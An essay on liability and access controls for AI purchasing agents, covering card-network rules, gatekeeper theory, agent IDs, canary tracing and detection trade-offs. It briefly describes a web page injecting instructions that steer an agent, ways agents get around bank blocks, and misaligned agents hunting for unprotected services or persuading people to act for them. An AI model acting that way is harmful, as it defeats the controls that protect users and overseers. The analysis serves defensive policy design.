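FBT Gibbons notes that mandates also protect against malicious text that tries to alter the agent's instructions as it passes an order to a merchant. They can't stop such text from influencing the agent earlier. For example, a web page might lead the agent to choose an expensive fare within the user's limits, and the signatures would all be valid.

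### What the card networks promise

Card networks have traditionally sorted payments into those a customer starts and those a merchant starts later with stored card details. An agent's purchase fits neither category well, according to FBT Gibbons. The customer isn't there when it happens, and the agent may have chosen a merchant she has never used.

Visa added rules for agents to its public rulebook in April 2026. According to Chargeflow, the October edition requires an agent provider to check the cardholder's identity and consent, set an expiry date for her instructions, buy only within her criteria, and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. But the cardholder is responsible for anything a registered provider does, as if she had made the payment herself.

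An agent that bought four non-refundable tickets would break Visa's rule about staying within the traveller's criteria. Visa could remove the agent's provider from the programme, but the traveller would still be responsible under Visa's rules. Those rules mainly bind banks and merchants, and can't remove her rights under Regulation Z. Visa hasn't created a separate dispute procedure for agents, so it isn't clear how a bank should apply the new rule when a customer complains. In July, Visa (2026) announced that agents in the programme were already buying from participating European merchants for real cardholders.

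Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent a special card token and records what the buyer wanted. FBT Gibbons found that Mastercard's public processing rules didn't mention agents, so banks have to infer who pays from rules about stored cards and ordinary disputes.

American Express has gone further than either. On 14 April it announced that it would protect customers from mistaken purchases by registered agents (Fortune, 2026). According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the protection is a future benefit for US credit cards, and the company can change its terms. Before a customer can get a refund, the agent must have sent American Express a purchase intent that the customer authenticated, and the customer must have tried to return the purchase where possible. The refund can cover the full price and other reasonable charges that the error caused.

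The traveller would have a strong claim under these terms, because anyone can check that four non-refundable tickets differ from one refundable ticket. If she had asked for the "best" flight, American Express could reject her claim as too subjective. Chargeflow says American Express can offer this protection more easily than Visa or Mastercard because it runs the network and also issues many of the cards, so it doesn't need thousands of banks to agree. American Express hasn't said whether it will recover the money from merchants or agent providers.

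OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with all three networks on 13 November. The user approves each purchase with a biometric check such as a face scan, and must approve it again if the merchant, items, amount or delivery details change. OpenAI's terms leave refunds and chargebacks to others unless the law requires otherwise.

| Scheme | Record of the customer's wishes | If the agent buys the wrong thing |
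|---|---|---|
| Visa's agent rules | Consent, criteria and expiry date | Cardholder answers for the provider; ordinary disputes remain |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Agent's token and recorded intent | No specific public rule |
| American Express protection (announced) | Authenticated purchase intent | American Express refunds eligible errors |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Biometric approval of the final order | Ordinary card protections; OpenAI doesn't fund refunds |

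### Who can prevent the error most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent, and nobody else needs to spend money on worse ones.

Suppose agents buy 10,000 tickets and 20 of the purchases go wrong, costing $750 each, or $15,000 in total. The table compares four precautions, each used alone. All the figures are invented.

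| Precaution | Total cost | Errors prevented | Loss avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reviews every order | $10,000 | 16 | $12,000 | $2,000 |
| Agent provider compares each order with the instructions | $500 | 15 | $11,250 | $10,750 |
| Airline asks the agent to confirm the quantity and fare type | $2,000 | 6 | $4,500 | $2,500 |
| Bank questions unusual orders | $5,000 | 2 | $1,500 | −$3,500 |

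The provider can prevent mistakes with the least effort here because it has both the instructions and the order. PYMNTS reported from the November conference that the bank may see what the agent spent but not what the customer authorised. Customers catch slightly more errors than the provider's check, but they have to spend time checking thousands of correct orders.

If customers bear all the losses, the check costs the provider $500 and saves it nothing directly. The provider might still pay for the check to attract customers, but few of them can compare how often different agents buy the wrong thing. If the provider bears the losses, the check saves it $11,250. The five remaining errors would cost $3,750, so the provider could cover them and the check for about 43 cents per purchase.

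A review by the customer makes more sense for expensive purchases. If an error cost $7,500 instead of $750, the five errors that get past the provider's check would cost an average of $3.75 per order. A review that takes a dollar's worth of the customer's time and catches 80% of them would then be worthwhile. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reported that shoppers were reluctant to give up the final click to confirm a purchase. The European Commission's proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November, would let consumers choose whether to confirm every contract, only those outside set limits, or none.

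If the provider had to cover every loss, customers might give careless instructions or falsely blame the agent for purchases they regretted, and a small provider might go bankrupt before it could pay. A fairer rule would make the provider pay when the order contradicts a clear instruction, and the customer pay when the instruction was vague. The airline should pay if it described the fare wrongly, as Air Canada had to in *Moffatt*. Insurance could cover small providers, and providers could negotiate with their model suppliers over errors that better training would prevent.

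### Do platforms block agents because they would pay?

Merchants normally bear the loss when a customer disputes an online card payment, and they also pay fees and staff to handle the dispute. Too many disputes can bring further penalties. In the United States and several other regions, Visa's monitoring programme flags a merchant when fraud reports and disputes total at least 1,500 in a month and reach 1.5% of its online Visa sales.

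Chargeflow gives an invented example of a shop where customers dispute 0.6% of ordinary orders. If agents placed 20% of the shop's orders and customers disputed 6% of those, its overall dispute rate would rise to 1.68%. If agents placed 10% of orders and customers disputed 3% of those, the rate would rise only to 0.84%. Chargeflow found no public figures for how often people dispute agents' purchases, so nobody outside the companies can say which case is more realistic.

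The banks' behaviour suggests that liability doesn't fully explain why they block agents. Wells Fargo holds customers responsible for their agents' actions but still reserves the right to block agents. JPMorgan stops agents from shopping with card numbers that customers give them, while agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). All four banks issue cards under the same federal law, so the law alone can't explain why only JPMorgan blocks these purchases. JPMorgan may expect more fraud, or want agents to use a payment method it can control.

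The same report describes how an agent can get around the block with a one-time virtual card from the payment company Stripe. Merchants complained that they pay more to accept it because the card networks class it as a commercial card. In that case, the workaround costs the merchant money even if the agent makes no mistake.

Delta stops agents from booking on its site, but American Express lists Delta among the supporters of its developer kit for agents. One possible explanation is that Delta would sell to agents if it knew who they were and who would pay for their errors. Another is that Delta wants agents to use a channel whose terms it can negotiate.

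A change in who bears the loss would better test why merchants block agents. Under Visa's scheme, the cardholder now answers for the provider's actions, so merchants who mainly fear liability should become more willing to admit agents that use it. If merchants keep blocking those agents while accepting human customers with similar dispute rates, it becomes more plausible that they do so to avoid losing advertising or direct contact with customers.

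### If the user acts, does the user pay?

The Ninth Circuit found that the customer, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's shop, which could also mean that she pays for the agent's mistakes. If the agent is only her tool, then she placed the order, and UETA's drafters would have agreed.

The person who uses a tool isn't necessarily responsible for every loss it causes. If a car's brakes fail, the manufacturer may have to pay for the damage even though someone else was driving. The Ninth Circuit decided only who had accessed a computer under hacking law, not who was bound by a purchase or whether Perplexity owed its users compensation for errors. A court could find that the customer made the purchase and still require the provider to refund her because its product failed to follow a clear instruction.

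For now, though, an American customer has few ways to make the provider pay. She would also have trouble proving the error if the agent ran in her own browser, where the ruling gives providers a reason to run it. She would need the provider's log to show that she told the agent to buy one refundable ticket. A right to obtain that log would therefore help her even if liability rules stayed the same.

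## Access controls as a safeguard against harmful agents

Liability rules mostly apply after an agent has done harm, and they help only if the victim can find somebody able to pay. A company that can refuse an agent may be able to prevent the harm. It can do this at a chokepoint, where an agent's actions must pass and somebody can check, limit or stop them. For the traveller's agent, the airline's checkout is one chokepoint and her bank's payment system is another.

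### When a third party should have to stop wrongdoing

The usual theory of such duties comes from financial fraud. A company that wants to sell shares on the strength of false accounts needs an auditor and often a lawyer, and either can stop the sale by refusing to cooperate. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people in that position for failing to refuse. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied the theory to internet companies and quotes Kraakman's four conditions. A legal duty makes sense if

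1. ordinary penalties can't deter serious misconduct,
2. gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it,
3. they can prevent it reliably, even when wrongdoers look for alternatives, and
4. the law can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent people, such as honest clients whom a nervous lawyer turns away.

Ordinary penalties can probably make a large agent provider more careful, because it has money and a reputation to lose. They do little against a fraudster nobody can identify. A misaligned agent, one that pursues aims neither its developer nor its user intended, is even harder to deter, because fines can influence only the people who run it, who may not know what it is doing.

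A duty on gatekeepers also has to improve on simpler rules. According to *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), it is justified only if it deters wrongdoing at a lower cost than the alternatives. A law that made airlines catch every mistaken order would probably fail this test, because the agent provider can catch them at far lower cost. The case is stronger for stolen accounts, because the thief does not intend to pay anyone.

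Gatekeepers have the most reason to stop harmful agents when they would bear the loss themselves. A bank that must refund stolen money will look for thieves without a new law. But an email service loses little if a customer's agent sends scam messages to people who use other services. In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) dispute the common view that market incentives are enough to make platforms behave well. They point out that platforms can profit from bad actors, many of whom could never pay for the harm they do, and that automated monitoring has made such actors easier to stop.

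Too much liability can lead a service to block agents that do more good than harm. Suppose an agent's booking is worth $30 to the traveller and $7 to the airline, and causes an average of $10 in harm to other people. The average net gain is $27. But if the airline had to pay for all the harm, it would lose an average of $3 per booking and block the agent.

Liability can also discourage companies from looking for harm. Zittrain describes two American cases about defamatory messages on early online services. In 1991 CompuServe escaped liability because the court believed it could not screen what its users posted. In 1995 Prodigy lost because it screened messages and so had acted as an editor. Congress reversed the Prodigy result a year later. A rule for agents could repeat the mistake if it made a shop that checked agents and missed a harmful one owe more than a shop that never checked.

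### Who can detect harm, and who can prevent it

Kraakman distinguished three roles, which Zittrain calls whistleblower, bouncer and chaperone. A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing to the authorities, a bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, and a chaperone knows a client well enough to supervise what they do. A network filter can act as a bouncer. An agent provider is much better placed to be a chaperone, because it has the user's instructions and a record of the agent's steps.

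| Gatekeeper | What it can observe | Its own reason to act | How a wrongdoer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Actions in its accounts | Refunds, server costs, lost customers | Choose another service |
| Bank or card network | Amounts, recipients, patterns across shops | Fraud losses | Use another payment method, or do harm that needs no payment |
| Network filter | Requests to many sites | Sites pay for protection | Work through an ordinary home connection |
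| Agent provider or model supplier | Instructions and most of the agent's steps | Reputation, some liability | Run a downloaded model on private hardware |

Payment companies have been effective chokepoints before. Mann and Seth Belzley considered them as possible gatekeepers against counterfeit goods and online gambling in *The promise of Internet intermediary liability*. Levchenko and colleagues later bought medicines, replica goods and software advertised in junk email for *Click Trajectories* (2011), and found that a handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of these products. The sellers could easily replace a blocked website, but finding another bank was harder. Blocking payments wouldn't stop an agent that leaks private messages, because no payment takes place.

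The agent provider can detect the widest range of harm, but it may fail to contain its own agents. In 2026, AI companies' models entered real companies' systems during testing, so services need defences that work even when a developer's safeguards fail.

### What a service can do at a chokepoint

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares these defences to road safety. Training an AI model to behave well is like teaching people to drive. Agent infrastructure, the paper's term for shared systems outside the agent, is like traffic lights and speed cameras, which also reduce the damage bad drivers do.

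A service first needs to know which agent it is dealing with. A signed web request can identify the provider, but two customers may give the same model different instructions, and an attacker may have taken over only one of their agents. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes an ID for each instance, roughly one user's session with the system. The ID could link to safety information, past incidents and any other agents that the instance created.

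An agent meant to recommend films might malfunction and start flooding discussion forums with messages. A forum can cancel the agent's token, but the agent can then move to the next forum. If every forum receives the same ID, the company running the agent can trace their reports to one faulty session and shut it down. Links between IDs could also help the police find the person behind a group of agents making scam calls, even if the first agent created the others through several companies.

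An ID is useful only if an attacker can't copy it onto another agent, so it needs to be cryptographically tied to its agent instance. Users can also break the links between agents, for instance by pasting an old conversation into a new session. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, starting with agents that move money or contact people. Services could set lower rate limits for agents without IDs but should still give them access.

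An ID doesn't prove that the user agreed to anything. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the OAuth permission framework with signed tokens that identify the user and the agent and record what the user has allowed the agent to do. A service could then check all three before acting on a request. In February 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, published a concept paper on how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents, including ways to authorise and log their actions.

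A reliable permission lets the service limit how much an agent does and how fast. If a faulty agent makes a $50 payment every second and nobody notices for ten minutes, it spends $30,000. If the bank allows only five payments an hour, the agent spends $250 in that time. The limit works even if the bank doesn't know whether a bug, a thief or a malicious web page caused the payments.

A service could also give agents a separate entrance, which Chan, Wei and colleagues call an agent channel. If harmful instructions began spreading from agent to agent, the service could close that channel while people went on using the website. Agents would have a reason to use the channel if it were faster and more reliable than the website. Chan, Wei and colleagues warned in 2025 that this incentive would weaken as agents became better at using ordinary pages, and agents have since improved a great deal.

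The service can require a person to confirm actions that are hard to reverse. This works best if requests are rare and easy to understand. Someone who receives 40 a day will probably start approving them without reading. Another AI system could review the routine cases and pass the unusual ones to a person, but it may miss what the agent is doing if the agent is more capable.

After an agent causes harm, records help investigators find out what went wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across several organisations, recommends logging each agent's actions and every message in which one agent hands work to another. It also recommends giving otherwise identical agents different IDs. Without these IDs, a log might show that one of 50 copies deleted a file but not which one.

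Detailed records are also a privacy risk, because an agent's log can reveal most of what its user did that day. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) separates monitoring from storage. A provider can check actions as they happen and stop dangerous ones without keeping a permanent copy. But some harm becomes visible only later. If an agent that screens job applicants is biased, people may not notice until they can compare hundreds of its decisions. The paper suggests that providers keep more detailed records for riskier tasks and give investigators only the parts they need.

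Once a service has found a harmful agent, it can revoke the agent's permission. This may not be enough if the agent has created other agents or already holds permissions elsewhere. The service may also be able to undo what the agent did, for example by cancelling an order or removing a message, but it can't make people forget a secret they have read. Easy reversals could make providers and users less careful, unless they pay part of the cost.

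Services can also warn one another. A shop that finds an agent testing stolen cards could send its ID to other shops and to the agent's provider. Such warnings may be the only way to learn about agents that people run on their own computers, which no provider monitors. However, a competitor could send false reports, and AI makes convincing ones easy to write. Companies may also hide incidents that embarrass them. Chan, Wei and colleagues point to aviation, where confidential reporting lets the industry learn from mistakes that people would otherwise hide.

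### Tracing an agent without an ID

Many harmful agents won't carry an accurate ID. The victim sees a scam call or an intrusion, while the company that supplies the model sees an account making requests. Neither can easily link the harm to the account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking them with a canary, a distinctive detail placed where the agent will read it.

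1. A victim reports the agent to an authorised investigator, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. The investigator puts the canary into a message or web page and notes when the agent reads it. The canary could be an invented reference number such as RMA-7T4Q19.
3. The investigator sends the canary and a narrow time window to the companies that might be supplying the model.
4. Each company searches its logs. If one finds the canary, it can identify the account, then warn the owner or suspend the account.

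A careful criminal could write software that removes unusual codes before the model sees them. To counter this, Chocron and colleagues use details that the agent needs for its task, such as the combination of subject and tone in a phone call. If the criminal's software changes those details, the agent can no longer hold a sensible conversation. In the researchers' tests, simple codes identified the right session almost every time when the agent's owner was not trying to hide, and the task-related details withstood attempts to remove them.

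The method needs a model supplier that keeps logs and cooperates. It can't trace an agent whose owner runs the model privately. Some suppliers also offer business customers minimal logging. Chan, Ezell and colleagues noted in 2024 that Google kept logs for 72 hours under one such arrangement, so an investigator who asked a week later would have found no logs.

### Rare harm and false alarms

When harmful agents are rare, even a very accurate detector can flag far more harmless sessions than harmful ones. Suppose a service handles a million agent sessions, of which 100 are harmful, and its detector catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 99 harmful sessions and 9,999 harmless ones.

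| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

If the service blocks every flagged session, it stops 99 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one block in 100 is correct. For half the blocks to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless session in 10,000.

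Blocking may still be worthwhile if the harm is large enough. Here the service blocks 101 harmless sessions for every harmful one it stops. If blocking a harmless session costs $10 in lost business and inconvenience, the average harmful session has to cost more than $1,010 for blocking to be worthwhile. A shop worried about $50 orders would do better to let the flagged sessions through. A bank might reasonably block them, because a thief could take a customer's savings.

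A service can block fewer honest customers by asking for more evidence before it blocks anyone. Suppose it sends each flagged customer a confirmation request, which stops 90% of the flagged sessions that are harmful and 2% of those that are harmless. It then stops 89 harmful sessions and about 200 harmless ones. Compared with blocking every flagged session, it stops ten fewer harmful sessions but turns away about 9,800 fewer honest customers. The other flagged customers lose only the time it takes to confirm.

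### What happens when some services don't check

Suppose 90% of services use a check that stops 80% of the harmful attempts it screens. If attackers choose services at random, the check stops 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of all attempts. If any service would suit their purpose and they can find the ones that don't check, it stops almost none. Better detection doesn't help in that case, because the attackers avoid the services that use it.

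Real attackers fall between these extremes. If half of them can switch freely and the other half need services chosen at random, the check stops 36% of all attackers. Someone who wants to empty a particular person's bank account has to get past that person's bank, but a spammer can use whichever service is easiest to enter. Access controls therefore protect specific accounts better than they reduce total abuse.

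Several checks in a row can catch harmful actions that any one of them would miss. Suppose the agent provider stops half of all harmful payments, the shop stops 80% of the rest, and the bank stops 60% of what remains. Only 4% get through. But this assumes that the three checks fail independently. If they all rely on a valid password, one stolen password may defeat all three. If their mistakes overlap completely, the provider and the bank stop only payments that the shop would also stop, and 20% get through.

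Each gatekeeper may also see too little to recognise the problem. In the traveller's case, neither the airline nor the bank knew that she wanted only one ticket. *Multiple Gatekeepers* finds similar gaps in American securities regulation, where several professionals each examine part of a transaction, and suggests reforms that would make them cooperate. For agents, this could mean sending the airline the signed limit of one ticket along with the order.

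### Users who get around a block

A strict block can make agents less safe. For example, the American bank restrictions of October 2026 may lead more customers to share their passwords with agents. Pattison and colleagues describe other ways around blocks, including copying the cookies from a signed-in browser and paying for software that solves CAPTCHAs. They also report that the head of product at X threatened to ban users who experimented with some kinds of automated access. Such threats give users a good reason to hide their agents.

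The best response is to offer honest users a better option than the workaround. Limited access for identified agents can be that option, and it gives providers a reason to disclose their agents.

It would also make detection easier. Suppose 900,000 of the million sessions in the earlier example move to a channel where limited permissions prevent serious harm, while all 100 harmful sessions stay outside. The same detector would then wrongly flag 999 harmless sessions instead of 9,999, and about one flag in 11 would be correct. Some harmful agents would probably use the official channel too, but they would face its limits on payments and speed.

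### When a gatekeeper fails

If thousands of services depend on the same few companies to check agents, one failure can affect all of them. On 18 November 2025, a configuration file for Cloudflare's bot-detection system grew too large and crashed the software that carried its customers' traffic. Many websites, including X and ChatGPT, were unavailable for about three hours. On some older systems, the same fault scored every visitor as a bot, so sites that blocked bots also blocked people.

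A stolen key could also let attackers impersonate a trusted provider's agents everywhere at once, and a wrong entry on a shared blocklist could cut an honest person off from her bank, email and travel bookings at the same time. Galilee and colleagues, who work for Cloudflare, warn that a few companies could come to control discovery, identity and payments. They argue that open standards would prevent this, and describe Cloudflare as one option among several.

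Open standards help, but a weak standard can be hard to replace. Chan, Wei and colleagues give the example of the protocol that directs traffic between internet networks, which lets a network announce a route without proving it is genuine. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within Pakistan and accidentally made the site unreachable worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a more secure version of the protocol, partly because each gains little until others do too.

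A service can prepare for failures by deciding what happens when a check is unavailable. An airline might let everyone keep searching for flights, since the risk is small, but pause purchases by agents until the check is working again. It could also accept IDs from several issuers and let customers appeal to a person. Accepting more issuers adds risk, because an attacker needs only the least careful one to approve a harmful agent. The airline can reduce this risk by accepting a new issuer's agents only for small purchases at first.

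### Safety powers for other purposes

A company that can stop harmful agents can use the same controls against competitors or critics. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Kadri (2021) describes how platforms concerned about their reputations and profits have used computer trespass laws to threaten and sue academics, journalists, businesses and others who entered their sites against the platforms' wishes. In *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, Laidlaw (2010) criticises gatekeeper theory for treating people outside the gate mainly as possible wrongdoers and paying little attention to their rights.

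Governments can also use private gatekeepers to avoid the procedures that bind public officials. In December 2010, after WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables and US politicians condemned it, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped processing donations to it, though no court had ordered them to. In 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ruled that Visa's local partner had to resume processing the payments. If people come to rely on agents for banking, travel and messages, a government could disrupt much of a person's life by getting one agent provider to suspend her.

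Monitoring creates a similar danger even if nobody blocks anything. Chan, Ezell and colleagues warn that agents' activity may be easier to watch than people's because so much of it passes through a few providers. The canary method could help a government find a journalist whose agent had read a particular page. Chocron and colleagues propose that model suppliers accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit how many they accept, and record them for audit. These safeguards depend on someone independent reading the records.

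*The New Gatekeepers* examines laws that require companies to police other companies, and warns that a badly designed duty can create "unaccountable authority". The usual response is to give gatekeepers public duties along with their power. A gatekeeper that blocks an agent for safety should name the risk, tell the user and allow an appeal. A regulator can then test whether the stated risk is a pretext. In an emergency, the gatekeeper could act first and explain within a day or two. These duties would make abuse easier to detect, but they offer little protection against a government that controls both the gatekeeper and the regulator.

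### Errors, fraud and misaligned agents

Access controls work best against everyday errors. An agent that has misunderstood its user usually doesn't try to hide, so it runs into the spending limit or the confirmation screen like any other visitor. The service can also reverse many of its mistakes. The main weakness of these controls is that they don't catch errors within the permitted limits, such as booking the wrong day at an acceptable price.

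Fraudsters look for services that don't check, and they often have a real customer's password. Identifying the agent does little to stop them, because they can use a reputable provider's agent. A badge of good behaviour may even attract dishonest users. Chan, Wei and colleagues cite a study by Benjamin Edelman, who found that websites with a well-known privacy seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Limits on new recipients and confirmation on the customer's own phone are more useful because they make stolen access less valuable, as are payment records, which help investigators trace the money.

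A misaligned agent could have a valid ID, a careful provider and its user's real permission, and nobody could tell from these what it will do next. A limit that a bank enforces on its own servers would still hold, whatever the agent's aims. But a capable agent might search for unprotected services more patiently than a fraudster would, or persuade a person to act for it. It could also do harm inside its developer's own systems, where a shop's or bank's controls don't apply and the developer has to monitor and contain it.

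Many copies of the same agent could also go wrong at once. Suppose 10 million people each let their agent spend up to $150 a day. A fault in the shared model could cost them $1.5 billion in a day without any agent exceeding its limit. Each bank might see only a modest rise in its own customers' spending. A card network or the agents' provider would have to add up payments by all the agents to notice the pattern. It would also need the power to pause them together, which would interrupt millions of purchases that people wanted.
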